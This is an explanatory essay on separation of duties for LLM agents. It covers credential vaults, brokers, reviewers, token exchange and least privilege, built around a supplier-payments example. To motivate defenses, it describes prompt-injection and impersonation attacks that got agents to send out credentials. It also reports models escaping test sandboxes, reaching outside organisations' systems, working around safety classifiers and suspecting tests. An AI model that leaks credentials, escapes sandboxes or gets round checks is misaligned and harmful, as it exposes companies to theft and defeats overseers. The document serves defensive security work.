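# Separating the reasoning model, the credential vault and the reviewer in LLM agents

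## How an agent that holds its own credentials is taken over

An LLM agent is a system that uses a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces text, to work on a task over many steps and act on other software. It can read files, search the web, send email or move money. Companies use agents to write code, sort inboxes and handle invoices. Most of this work requires a login, so an agent needs passwords or their machine equivalents, and the simplest way to supply them is to give them to the agent directly. Anyone who takes control of the agent then gains access to everything those credentials open. To address this risk, one family of security designs splits the agent into three parts: a reasoning component that holds no secrets, a vault that supplies credentials only to permitted calls, and a reviewer that must approve sensitive actions.

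### Agents, tool calls and credentials

An agent's model has access to the network and the disk only through an ordinary program around it, called the harness. The harness sends the model a text containing the user's task and a description of the available tools, such as one that reads an inbox and one that makes a payment. The model responds with text, which may include a tool call, a structured request with a tool's name and its arguments, such as the account and amount for a payment. The harness runs the matching function, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer. The model and harness together form the reasoning component.

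The model receives the user's instructions, the contents of an email and the output of a tool as one stretch of text. Formatting and training help it tell which parts are instructions to follow and which are only data to work on, but nothing enforces the distinction.

An API key is a long random string that a service issues so that a program can use its API (application programming interface, through which programs access the service). Many API keys work until somebody revokes them. A bearer token is any credential that works for whoever presents it, as most API keys do. The service checks that the string is valid, but not who sent it or from which machine. Some services also make the sender prove possession of a separate cryptographic key. A plain bearer token has no such protection, so anyone who copies it can use it, and the owner may not notice because the original still works.

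A short-lived token is a bearer token that expires after minutes or hours, which limits how long a thief can use it. Programs that need longer access often also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that they exchange for new short-lived tokens. A thief who steals the refresh token can therefore usually keep obtaining new short-lived tokens after the old ones expire.

### The payments agent

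Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. In the unsafe version, a single process reads the supplier mailbox, matches invoices to orders, decides what to pay and calls the bank's API. The bank token is stored in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a process when it starts and that any code in the process can read. Storing a token this way is very common, mostly because it takes one line.

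An email arrives from someone writing as a known supplier, asking the company to use new bank details. Suppliers do change banks, but criminals also send this kind of message. If the email is fraudulent and the agent updates the record, the next invoice payment goes to the criminal, and perhaps several more do before the real supplier complains.

A message that gets the agent to send out the bank token is worse, because the thief can then call the bank from another machine and do anything the token permits until someone revokes it, even if the agent is shut down. In this set-up, the code that reads a stranger's email also holds the token.

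### Causes of compromise

Here, a component is compromised when it acts for an attacker, or against its user's intent for any other reason. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks into user misuse, model misbehavior and external attackers. A slightly finer division is useful for the payments agent, because a defense against one cause can be useless against another.

The best-known cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the model reads to divert it from its user's task. The injection is direct if the instructions arrive in the user's own prompt, and indirect if they arrive through a web page, an attachment or an email. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) distinguishes indirect injection from "agent phishing", in which an attacker sends a believable request with nothing hidden in it and the agent grants it without checking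 who sent it. Varonis acknowledges that some cases fall in between, and the supplier's email could be either.

The simplest attack is an impersonation email, which takes little skill. Varonis gave an inbox agent a mailbox containing mock credentials, then emailed it from an outside Gmail account, posing as a team lead with a production emergency. The agent searched the mailbox and sent back cloud keys, database passwords and server logins, even when it had been configured to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests. The same agent stopped at a malicious login-consent request after checking where it led, so the failure came from misjudging who was asking rather than from general gullibility. Varonis, which sells data-security products, doesn't report how many times it ran the test, so the result shows that the attack can work but not how often.

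A deceived user is harder to defend against, because the bad instruction comes from the person the agent is supposed to obey. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher phished an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a ready-made prompt. Most of the prompt looked like routine set-up work, but one step had the agent read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its model-level defenses rely on the user's intent, and because the instruction came from the user, there was nothing unusual for a classifier to detect. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result shows how reliably the theft works after a successful phish. It doesn't show how many phishing attempts would succeed.

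Even without an attacker, an overeager model can finish a task by taking steps the user never allowed. Anthropic tested for this in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit which files and network addresses an agent's code can reach. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But suspicion of being in a test appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. A model's unauthorized steps can also harm outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world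 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity evaluations and entered the real systems of three organizations.

An agent can also do damage by honest mistake. The payments agent might misread a decimal comma and pay a hundred times too much. Mistakes can expose secrets too. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026), at the identity-management company Okta, had an agent fill in an inquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a model built without the usual safety restrictions, and its instructions mentioned a credential management tool. It put its entire store of credentials, including passwords and an API key, into the email address field, although nobody had attacked it or asked for them.

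The last cause is a misaligned model, which pursues its own goal against its user. There is much less to report on this cause than on the others. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found rare cases, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model attributes these cases to the model trying to finish the user's task and reports no overtly malicious actions. It also rates the model among the most capable the company has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, so the absence of malicious actions in monitoring is limited evidence that none occurred.

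Any of the five causes can leak the bank token if the agent can reach it. Anthropic's engineers note that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected route.

### From introduction to reuse elsewhere

How does a secret travel from a developer's keyboard to a thief's machine? Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide the route into five stages. They work for Corvic AI, which sells a credential vault, but the division doesn't depend on the product. The payments agent passes through it like this:

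1. **Introduction.** A reusable secret enters the system through a message, a source file, a prompt template or a tool's configuration. The developer puts the bank token in the agent's settings.
2. **Propagation.** The system copies it. A call to the bank fails, and the harness writes the whole request to a log, token included. The agent later reads the log to find the error. Now the token is in the model's context and the conversation history, and possibly in a memory store that outlives the session.
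3. **Trigger.** Something prompts disclosure or misuse. It may be an injected instruction in a supplier's email or a malicious tool response, but an ordinary model error will do.
4. **Execution.** The token's authority turns the event into damage. A token that only reads balances leaks information, whereas one that can create payments moves money.
5. **Persistence.** A long-lived bearer token goes on working outside the original agent, session and company network.

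Carelessly placed secrets, which supply the first stage, are common. Kenney and colleagues cite the security vendor GitGuardian, which found about 23.8 million hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits made during 2024, up 25% on the year before. They note that a detected secret is not necessarily live. The second stage is the easiest to overlook. Logs and conversation histories are designed to keep what they record, so a company that deletes a secret from one of them still has to find the other copies.

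Kenney and colleagues argue that a design can eliminate the first two stages by never putting a reusable secret where the model or its code can see it. They argue that the last two remain possible because an agent without secrets can still request a destructive operation it has permission to perform. This seems right for execution but too pessimistic for persistence, since a thief can't replay a token that never leaked. Their own ratings, which are expert judgments on an ordinal scale, support this distinction. A vault lowers the risk from replayed long-lived tokens from 20 to 8, but lowers the risk from over-privileged connections only from 20 to 15.

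### What it takes to get a secret out

A model's training should help at the trigger stage, and sometimes it does. Kirk and Daly ran their tests on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that can read files, browse and run commands on its owner's computer. Agents built on Claude models often noticed suspicious requests and stayed wary for the rest of the conversation. One acknowledged that it had live credentials in its context and refused to write code that would have exposed them.

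In other runs, credentials leaked. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and playing an IT helpdesk administrator fetched a Wi-Fi password from the computer's keychain and sent it to an attacker over the messaging service Telegram. The user had earlier clicked "always allow" for certain keychain items, so no approval prompt appeared. In a second test, the testers assumed that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account the owner used to give the agent orders. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed that posting a token in the chat would be unsafe. The refresh token still ended up there after the testers split the job into steps that each looked harmless and wiped the agent's short-term context between them.

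In another test the agent handed over the refresh token for a Gmail account when asked, then immediately warned that this was a security risk and recommended revoking it. The warning was accurate and came one message too late. It suggests that a model's ability to recognize a leak is no guarantee that it will prevent one. (Okta, like Varonis, sells products in this area, and Kirk and Daly describe individual runs, so nobody should read a failure rate into them.)

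### How often injection succeeds

Only benchmarks provide attack success rates, and most of them come from the security firm Gray Swan. These benchmarks run prepared attacks against a model in simulated agent tasks and count how many work. The success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts, so results usually come as a pair.

| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
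| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100, adaptive |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Indirect Prompt Injection | – | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Indirect Prompt Injection | – | 20.0% within 15 |

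The Opus 4.5 row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.7 row from Anthropic's engineers, and the rest from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). "Adaptive" means that the attacker adjusts each attempt based on the earlier ones. The one-attempt column does not show that Opus 4.8 was a step back from Opus 4.7, because the two were tested on different benchmarks. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that the newer benchmark, which has 28 scenarios, replaced Agent Red Teaming because Claude models had nearly saturated the older test.

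Newer results continue this trend, at least for the leading models. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, its most robust model yet on the newer benchmark. For agents that operate a web browser, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 scenarios, though it also cites OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. Models still vary widely. On a Gray Swan tracker that covers many developers, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. A company that chooses its model on price may get one that is highly vulnerable to these attacks.

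For the payments agent, the repeated-attempts column is the relevant one, because anyone can email the agent and sending another email is free. If attempts on Opus 5 were independent, a 0.2% success rate per attempt would add up to about 3% over 15 attempts. The measured 2.0% is a little lower, probably because some scenarios are safe against every attack while others are easy to exploit. An attacker can also spread attempts across many companies. Taken at face value, the 0.2% rate means that one well-made email to each of a thousand companies with such an agent would succeed at about two of them. In the unsafe design, each success can give the attacker the bank token.

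These rates also cover only indirect injection. They exclude attacks in which a user pastes a stranger's prompt into the agent in good faith, which succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts in Anthropic's exercise.

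## What separation of duties means and how it applies to an agent

In the unsafe payments agent, one process both decides on a payment and holds the token needed to make it. Accountants have long refused to let one employee both approve and make a payment. Under separation of duties, a sensitive operation requires at least two parties to act, and each can stop it by refusing. A party can be a person, a program or an organization. None of them has to be especially trustworthy, because a thief who controls only one party can't complete the operation.

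### From bookkeeping to computer systems

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for computers that many people share. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organizations can look after the keys. Banks do this with safe-deposit boxes, and armies do it with nuclear weapons that fire only if two people each give the correct command. With the keys held separately, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. For an LLM agent, the important risk is deception, and an attacker who fools one keyholder still needs the other key.

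Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles also include least privilege, which means that each program and user has only the privileges the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Separation of privilege depends on complete mediation, because requiring two keys is little use if there is a way to reach the object without a check. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed. They offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

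David Clark and David Wilson brought the accountants' version of separation of duties into computer security in 1987. Military security policy at the time dealt mainly with who could read a secret. Clark and Wilson argued that companies worry more about fraud and error, which show up as false changes to their records. They proposed that staff change important data only through approved programs that keep the books consistent, and that different people carry out each part of an operation. In their purchasing example, one person authorizes the order, another records the delivery, another records the invoice and another authorizes payment. An employee who could do all four could invent a supplier and pay it.

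That October, researchers held a three-day workshop in response to the paper, according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Clark and Wilson's formal rules didn't fit all commercial practice. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, described a widely used product that didn't meet the rules, even though it protected financial transactions and enforced a sensible separation of duty. Separation of duty is therefore broader than any one model of it.

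The current official wording is in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards. Under control AC-5, an organization identifies the duties that need separating and sets its system permissions to match. The aim is to make abuse harder for anyone acting alone. NIST says, for example, that the staff who administer access control shouldn't also administer the audit records, and this applies directly to agents. NIST also notes that violations can span several systems, so an organization that checks one system at a time can miss them.

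Elsewhere in the catalogue, NIST treats separation of privilege and separation of duty as equivalent and describes two ways to arrange it. The parties can act at the same time, as with the nuclear weapon, or in sequence, with each step enabling the next and nobody able to enable more than one step.

### The parties in an agent

In the split payments agent, the reasoning component reads the supplier's email and proposes a payment. The reviewer, which can be a set of fixed rules, another model or a person, decides whether the payment may go ahead. If the reviewer approves, a service called the broker fetches the bank token from the vault, attaches it to the request and calls the bank. An auditor checks the record afterwards.

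In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built and tested a similar arrangement for an agent that runs commands on a computer. A planner drafts each action. A policy gate, a reviewer made of fixed rules in ordinary code, approves or refuses it. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor checks the log on a schedule. Jing named the design after the Three Departments of imperial China, where one office drafted, a second reviewed and a third executed.

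A simpler approach would be to leave the agent undivided and instruct its model to ask for approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave this instruction to three models from different families and had each rule on 150 cases, five times per case. Together they permitted 78.1% of the plainly dangerous operations. When a case disguised the dangerous command, for instance by writing a file path in an unusual way, they permitted it 94.7% of the time. One model treated the words "please execute this" as the required approval and permitted every dangerous operation. The other two required confirmation even for legitimate deletions. Even with the randomness setting at zero, the models gave the same ruling all five times in only about half to two-thirds of cases, depending on the model.

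Jing's single-author paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and the models ruled on written cases from Jing's own benchmark, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings. The structural problem would remain even with better models, though, because one party, the agent, would still decide both when it needs approval and whether it has it.

Adding a second agent doesn't automatically solve this. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, people can't approve their own requests, but agents can by routing them through each other. A reviewer counts as a second party only if the reasoning component can't instruct it, rewrite its rules or impersonate it.

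### The smallest-set test

A reader can check any design for separation of duties with a pencil. For each harm, list the smallest sets of components whose compromise is enough to cause it. "Smallest" means that if you remove any member from a set, the remaining members can no longer cause the harm. The duties are separated for that harm only if no set on the list has just one member. (Reliability engineers do the same thing with machine failures and call the results minimal cut sets.)

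*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Android phones. One app can read the owner's Gmail credentials but can't reach the internet. Another can reach the internet but can't read the credentials. Neither can leak them alone, but the first can pass them to the second. The smallest set for the harm "somebody outside gets the credentials" therefore contains both apps.

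Suppose that after the split, the payments agent's broker accepts requests only from the reasoning component and only with the reviewer's approval, but the reasoning component can still send ordinary email without approval. The last column adds a requirement at the bank, which won't release a payment until the reviewer has approved it there too, using a login that isn't kept in the vault.

| Harm | One process | After the split | Split, plus approval at the bank |
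|---|---|---|---|
| A thief gets the bank token | {agent} | {vault}, {broker} | {vault}, {broker} |
| Money goes to a criminal's account | {agent} | {vault}, {broker}, {reasoning component, reviewer} | {vault, reviewer}, {broker, reviewer}, {reasoning component, reviewer} |
| Invoices leak by email | {agent} | {reasoning component} | {reasoning component} |

As the middle column shows, splitting the agent is not enough to separate the duties for a fraudulent payment, because anyone who takes over the vault or the broker has the token and can pay whomever they like. But the split does mean that the reasoning component is no longer a single point of failure. This matters a lot because the reasoning component is the part that reads strangers' email. The vault and broker can be fairly small programs that never interpret email.

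To complete the separation, the company needs the bank to require approval from a second login before it releases a payment. NIST calls this dual authorization, or two-person control, and suggests rotating the people involved to reduce the risk of collusion. It also cautions that waiting for two approvals can be dangerous in an emergency, although that seldom applies to supplier invoices. Storing both bank logins in the same vault would make the vault a single point of failure again.

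The bottom row shows why the test has to be applied to each harm separately. The split does not prevent invoice leaks, because the reasoning component can both read invoices and send email. The company could fix this by sending outgoing mail through the reviewer as well, but this would require many more reviews.

The test is reliable only if it covers every route to the harm. Suppose the reviewer is a rule that allows payments only to accounts on the supplier record. If the reasoning component can edit that record, it can replace the account number and then request a payment that the rule allows. Each step looks routine, but the reasoning component has done the harm alone. The test should also cover people, because an administrator who can change the reviewer's rules and read the vault can do the harm alone, however well the software is divided.

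The auditor appears in none of the sets, because checking the record afterwards doesn't stop a payment. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this kind of protection to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. The thief gets the files, but the owner sees the damage. They added that a clever attacker can often undo digital damage. The agent must therefore not be able to edit its own log.

The test can't show whether the components in a set could all fail from the same cause. If a single email can fool both the reasoning component and the reviewer, a set made up of those two behaves as if it had one member.

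### Least privilege, sandboxing and OpenSSH

Several older protections resemble separation of duties and often accompany it. The easiest to confuse with it is least privilege, which limits each party to the permissions its job requires. A company can follow least privilege perfectly and still leave one party able to do harm alone, because those permissions may be enough. For example, an agent that pays suppliers needs permission to pay them, and it could misuse that permission to make a fraudulent payment.

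Ji and colleagues build least privilege into their definition of privilege escalation, which covers any action by an agent beyond the minimum that the user's task requires. The minimum includes the details of each action, so paying the right amount to the wrong account counts as escalation. They acknowledge that nobody usually knows this minimum in advance, which makes the definition hard to enforce directly. Here, escalation has the narrower meaning of gaining, after a compromise, access or effects beyond those the compromised component was given. An agent with permission to pay any account therefore doesn't escalate when it pays a criminal, because it already had that power. The remedy is to make that power depend on somebody else's consent.

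A sandbox limits what one component can reach, but it doesn't require independent approval of what that component does. If the payments agent's sandbox allows access to the bank's API, the agent can send any payment through it. Adding a reviewer without a sandbox isn't enough either, because the agent may find a way around the review.

Jing's measurements illustrate how much the two depend on each other. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent could act directly and 7.7% with the full design. In two versions that differed only in the sandbox, attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time without it and 7.7% with it, so the sandbox stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past everything else. The 7.7% is based partly on a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, the overall rate was nearly the same, at 7.6%. But many individual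 attacks had different outcomes than predicted, so the average is more credible than the prediction for any single attack.

The closest equivalent in ordinary software is privilege separation, which Provos, Friedl and Honeyman introduced into OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely (*Preventing Privilege Escalation*, 2003). An OpenSSH server must hold a private key, carry out some operations with full administrator rights, and handle network traffic from anyone who connects. In the older design, a bug in the traffic-handling code could give a stranger control of the machine.

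Provos and colleagues split the program into two processes. An unprivileged child handles all the network traffic and has no access to the file system until the user has logged in. A privileged process, the monitor, waits for the child's requests. It has a short table of permitted requests for each stage of the connection, some of which it will grant only once. If the child requests anything else, the monitor shuts down. The child never receives the private key. When it needs a signature, it sends a request to the monitor, which returns only the signature. They report that the split would have contained known vulnerabilities in earlier versions, including some that nobody had discovered when they wrote it, and that it did not noticeably slow the program.

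A broker for an LLM agent does much the same with a bank token. But OpenSSH doesn't separate duties by the smallest-set test, because the monitor both checks the request and carries it out, so an attacker who takes over the monitor needs no one else. Provos and colleagues accepted this because they aimed to shrink the amount of code running with special privileges, not to require two parties. OpenSSH's requests are also easier to check than an agent's. The login protocol allows only a few kinds of request in a known order, so a table can settle whether a request is proper, but a table couldn't settle whether a supplier has really changed banks.

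### Dividing information and dividing powers

A more recent family of designs splits the agent's model in two according to what each half may read. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob et al., 2026) traces these designs to the dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model can use tools but reads only trusted text, such as the user's request. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. It puts its results into variables that the privileged model can refer to by name but can't read. Ordinary code reads a variable's contents only when it runs an action that uses it.

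In the payments agent, the privileged model might write a plan like "put the account number from this email into X, then pay the invoice to X". It never receives the email, so an instruction hidden there can't reach it. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) extends this design. Its privileged model writes the plan before any untrusted data comes in, and a purpose-built interpreter applies security policies as it runs the plan.

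A programming agent can't plan all its steps in advance, because it has to look at an error, form a guess, try something and look again. Twin Agent is an attempt to keep the split without a fixed plan. An Explore Agent reads everything, including the untrusted text and a record of the other agent's actions so far, but can't take privileged actions. A Safe Agent takes those actions without reading the untrusted text. Before each step, the Explore Agent may send a short hint about what to do next. The system shortens or blocks hints above a set length and runs each one through an injection detector. In the programming version, the Safe Agent edits the code and runs commands but never reads the bug report, which a stranger may have written.

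Hu and colleagues report that this prevents injection attacks while keeping task performance high. They say this assumes that attackers can rarely take over the strongest models with a short message. That may be reasonable for software, but it seems less so for payments, because an international bank account number has at most 34 characters and a false one would easily fit in a hint.

These designs divide information, whereas separation of duties divides powers. In the dual LLM pattern, the privileged model can still make a payment on its own. If the pattern works, it protects that model from prompt injection in emails, but hostile text is only one cause of compromise. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the malicious instruction came in the user's own prompt, which the pattern treats as trusted. A limit on what the model reads also doesn't stop it if it makes a mistake or pursues its own goal.

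Agent phishing, in which an email openly gives new bank details, also succeeds. The quarantined model copies the account number correctly, the privileged model's plan runs as written, and the money goes to the criminal, who never had to take over either model. To prevent this, the system has to check whether an account number from an email is trustworthy enough to pay. CaMeL's policies could require this check, and to that extent CaMeL divides powers as well as information.

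With separation of duties, the designer lets the reasoning component read anything, assumes that it will sometimes go wrong and makes sure it can't complete a task alone. This protects against more causes of compromise, but each proposal depends on the quality of the review.

The two approaches combine well. One model reads the email and fills in a form with the invoice number, amount and account. A second model, which never sees the email, proposes the payment. The reviewer compares the account with the supplier record, and the broker pays. Dividing the information reduces the number of bad proposals, and dividing the powers limits the harm from any that still get made. The reviewer's reading should also be restricted, at least if the reviewer is a model. Ji and colleagues point to attacks in which the injected text also compromised the model that was supposed to catch it.

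### The argument in five premises

The case for splitting the agent comes down to five premises, each of which has an obvious line of attack.

1. Something will sometimes compromise the reasoning component. A skeptic can reply that models are getting better at resisting injection so quickly that the remaining risk may not justify the extra machinery.
2. The reasoning component holds no secret that would let it do the harm alone. It may not need one, however, if it can persuade the broker to use the secret on its behalf, a problem known as the confused deputy.
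3. Every route to the harm passes through the reviewer and the vault. Real companies have forgotten API keys, shared logins and administration tools that bypass both.
4. The action that runs is the action that the reviewer approved. Details can change between approval and execution, for example if the approved payment refers to a file and someone edits the file.
5. The reviewer and the vault don't fail for the same reason as the reasoning component. If the reviewer is a similar model reading the same email, it may well fall for the same trick.

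If the premises hold, a compromise of the reasoning component alone yields only effects that the reviewer lets through and the vault's credentials permit.

The conclusion only describes what happens when a compromise occurs, so it would follow even if the first premise were false. The first premise is the reason to spend money on the other four. The conclusion depends on all four of those, and a company can't make up for a missing one by being thorough about the rest. For example, a perfect vault doesn't help if an old API key still works, and a careful reviewer doesn't help if the agent can change the payment after approval.

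Separation of duties limits the damage an attacker can do but doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose the reviewer allows only payments of up to €10,000 to accounts already on the supplier record, which the agent can't edit, and the bank token can only create payments. An attacker who fully controls the reasoning component then can't send money to a new account. The attacker can still make the company pay a real supplier twice or pay an invoice for goods that never arrived, and this may be enough for the attack to succeed if the attacker is one of the suppliers on the record.

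## How a vault lets an agent act without seeing the secret

The second premise in the argument for splitting the agent is that the reasoning component holds no secret that would let it do the harm alone. The bank still requires a token with every request, so the broker adds one from the vault after the request leaves the agent. The agent can still pay suppliers, but it can't copy the token into a log or email it to anyone.

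### One payment, step by step

Before the agent runs, an administrator puts the bank token in the vault and creates a connector, a record that describes one outside service. In the vault that Kenney and colleagues describe, a connector includes the service's web address, the names of its secrets and where each secret belongs in a request. Each secret usually goes in a header, one of the short labeled lines that come before the body, or main content, of a web request. The agent's code receives only the connector's identifier.

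Suppose an invoice for €4,200 falls due. The payment then goes like this:

1. **The agent names a connector and an operation.** The model writes a tool call that asks the "bank" connector to create a payment of €4,200 to a certain account. The call contains no token, because the model has never had one.
2. **The broker checks the session.** The request carries a session token, which identifies this run of the agent and the user it works for. The broker looks up which connectors the session may use. If the action is sensitive, the broker also waits for the reviewer's approval.
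3. **The broker fetches the secret.** It asks the vault for the bank token, which the vault decrypts for this call.
4. **The broker attaches the secret for the declared address only.** It writes the token into the header of a request to the bank. If an injected instruction makes the agent send the request to some other website, the broker adds nothing, and that website receives no credential.
5. **The broker makes the call and returns the result.** The agent gets the bank's answer, such as a payment number, without the header that contained the token. The broker should also clean error messages, because a service may repeat parts of a failed request in them.

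The address check in step 4 is essential. If the broker attached the token to requests for any address, an attacker could collect it by having the agent call a server the attacker controls.

The session token is also a secret, but a much less valuable one. It works only at the broker and only for that session's connectors, and anyone who holds it faces the same checks as the agent. The company can also cancel it without changing anything at the bank.

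### Four ways to attach the secret

The simplest method is a proxy, a program that outgoing traffic passes through, which adds a header containing the secret. Docker, a company that makes software for running programs in isolation, does this for coding agents in its sandboxes. According to Docker's *Credentials*, the proxy is configured with which traffic to match, which header to write and what value to put there. The user supplies the value on their own computer, outside the sandbox. Some programs won't start without an API key, so the sandbox has an environment variable set to a dummy value such as "proxy-managed". The proxy can also fetch the secret from a password manager when it needs it, so that Docker's own store contains only a reference. Either way, the real secret stays out of reach of code inside the sandbox. But the proxy gets its secrets from the user's computer, so code that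 escapes the sandbox reaches the machine that can supply them.

Another method attaches the credential to a resource when the sandbox starts. Anthropic does this for Git, the program developers use to track and share code. The service uses a repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox, then adds the token to Git's connection to the original repository. The agent can fetch and send code with ordinary Git commands without ever handling the token.

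The safety of this method depends on where the token is stored. In an ordinary Git set-up, a token included in the remote repository's URL is stored in a text file that any code in the sandbox can read. Anthropic says its tokens are never reachable from the sandbox but doesn't explain where the Git token is kept. *Managed Agents*, a set of developer notes on a third-party site, suggests that a proxy adds the token after the request leaves the sandbox. If so, Anthropic's version is a proxy that adds a header to requests for one repository, and a company that copies the idea without the proxy may leave its token in a file the sandbox can read.

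The third method replaces a placeholder with the secret at the edge of the network. It suits command-line tools, which usually read a key from an environment variable and add it to their requests. In Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the variable contains a meaningless placeholder, and a proxy replaces it with the real key as the request leaves. OpenAI does the same for the sandboxes it hosts. The tools need no changes, and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists a tool from Ramp, a company-spending platform, among those that already work this way.

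An administrator can limit the swap to certain hosts and to either the header or the body of the request. Anthropic warns that under the "unrestricted" setting, only the sandbox's general network policy limits where the secret can go. Swapping in the body is risky because agents often fill it with text they are working on. If the payments agent follows an injected instruction to type the placeholder into a payment's reference field, a proxy that swaps in the body writes the real bank token there, and the recipient can read it on a bank statement. Anthropic's proxy swaps in both places by default, but most companies can turn off the body swap because most services accept a key in the header.

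Placeholders also fail for some services. Amazon's cloud, for example, expects the client to send a signature computed from the secret instead of the secret itself, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. That failure is harmless, but programs that use a stored secret to obtain a second token create a security risk. The proxy changes only outgoing requests, so the second token arrives in the sandbox in full, where the agent can read it. Anthropic advises customers to obtain that token themselves and store it in the vault.

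Bhinder (2026), in *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential*, describes a placeholder broker at the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs. The company already kept its secrets in HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secret store, and adapted an open-source broker to read from it, so the store didn't have to change. Bhinder warns that a buggy broker can leak the key, attach the wrong secret or "fail open", meaning that it lets requests through when a check breaks. A review of the new code before release found that the broker loaded a login token at start-up but never validated it, so a bad token would have failed silently later.

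### Exchanging tokens for each call

The fourth method is to get a new token for each call. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a standard way to do this in OAuth, a system that lets a program use someone's account without their password. An OAuth authorization server issues access tokens, each with scopes that define what the token permits.

Suppose Alice in accounts starts the payments agent, and the broker holds a token that shows this. For each payment, the exchange works as follows:

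1. The broker sends Alice's token to the authorization server and proves its own identity.
2. It names the bank as the target and asks for a scope that covers only creating payments.
3. The server checks the broker, Alice's token and its own policy.
4. It issues a new token for use at the bank. In the standard's example, the new token is valid for 60 seconds.
5. The broker calls the bank with the new token.

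This works only if the bank accepts tokens from that authorization server. A service that accepts only a fixed API key still needs one of the other methods.

The new token can identify only Alice, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. The bank then can't tell the agent's payments from hers. With delegation, the token names Alice as the user and the broker as the party acting for her, and it can list earlier parties in the chain. Delegation is better for an auditor, but support for it is uneven. McGuinness (2026) notes that existing standards don't define a consistent way to record who is acting for whom, and proposes a common format in the draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*.

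Exchanging a token doesn't cancel the original. If the company later revokes Alice's token, the tokens already issued from it may keep working until they expire, which is another reason to give them short lifetimes. The server should also require the broker to prove its identity. Otherwise, anyone who steals Alice's token can exchange it for others.

A 60-second token lifetime protects well against theft but very little against a compromised agent, because the broker obtains a new token each time the agent requests a payment.

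Short token lifetimes are awkward for agents that work for hours. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, notes that OAuth deployments often assume short interactions, whereas an agent's task may run for a long time and need more permissions along the way. A vault can handle token expiry by keeping the refresh token and renewing the access token itself. Anthropic's vault does this, and nobody can change the address it sends the refresh token to once the credential has been created. If an administrator replaces a key in the vault, running agents pick up the change without a restart.

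The methods differ in what they leave within the agent's reach:

| Method | What the agent holds | What a compromised agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy adds a header | A connector's name or a dummy value | Calls to the declared address |
| Credential wired into a resource | A working connection to one repository | That repository, plus the token if it sits in a readable file |
| Placeholder swapped at the edge | A placeholder | Calls to the allowed hosts, plus any token that a service sends back |
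| Broker exchanges tokens | Nothing that works at the bank | Calls that the broker agrees to make |
| Agent exchanges tokens itself | A working short-lived token | The token until it expires, and probably new ones |

All of these designs leave the agent some authority, since its calls still have effects. But the agent no longer holds the credential, so it can't use the credential from another machine without the broker's checks.

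### Why a server can't pass on its caller's token

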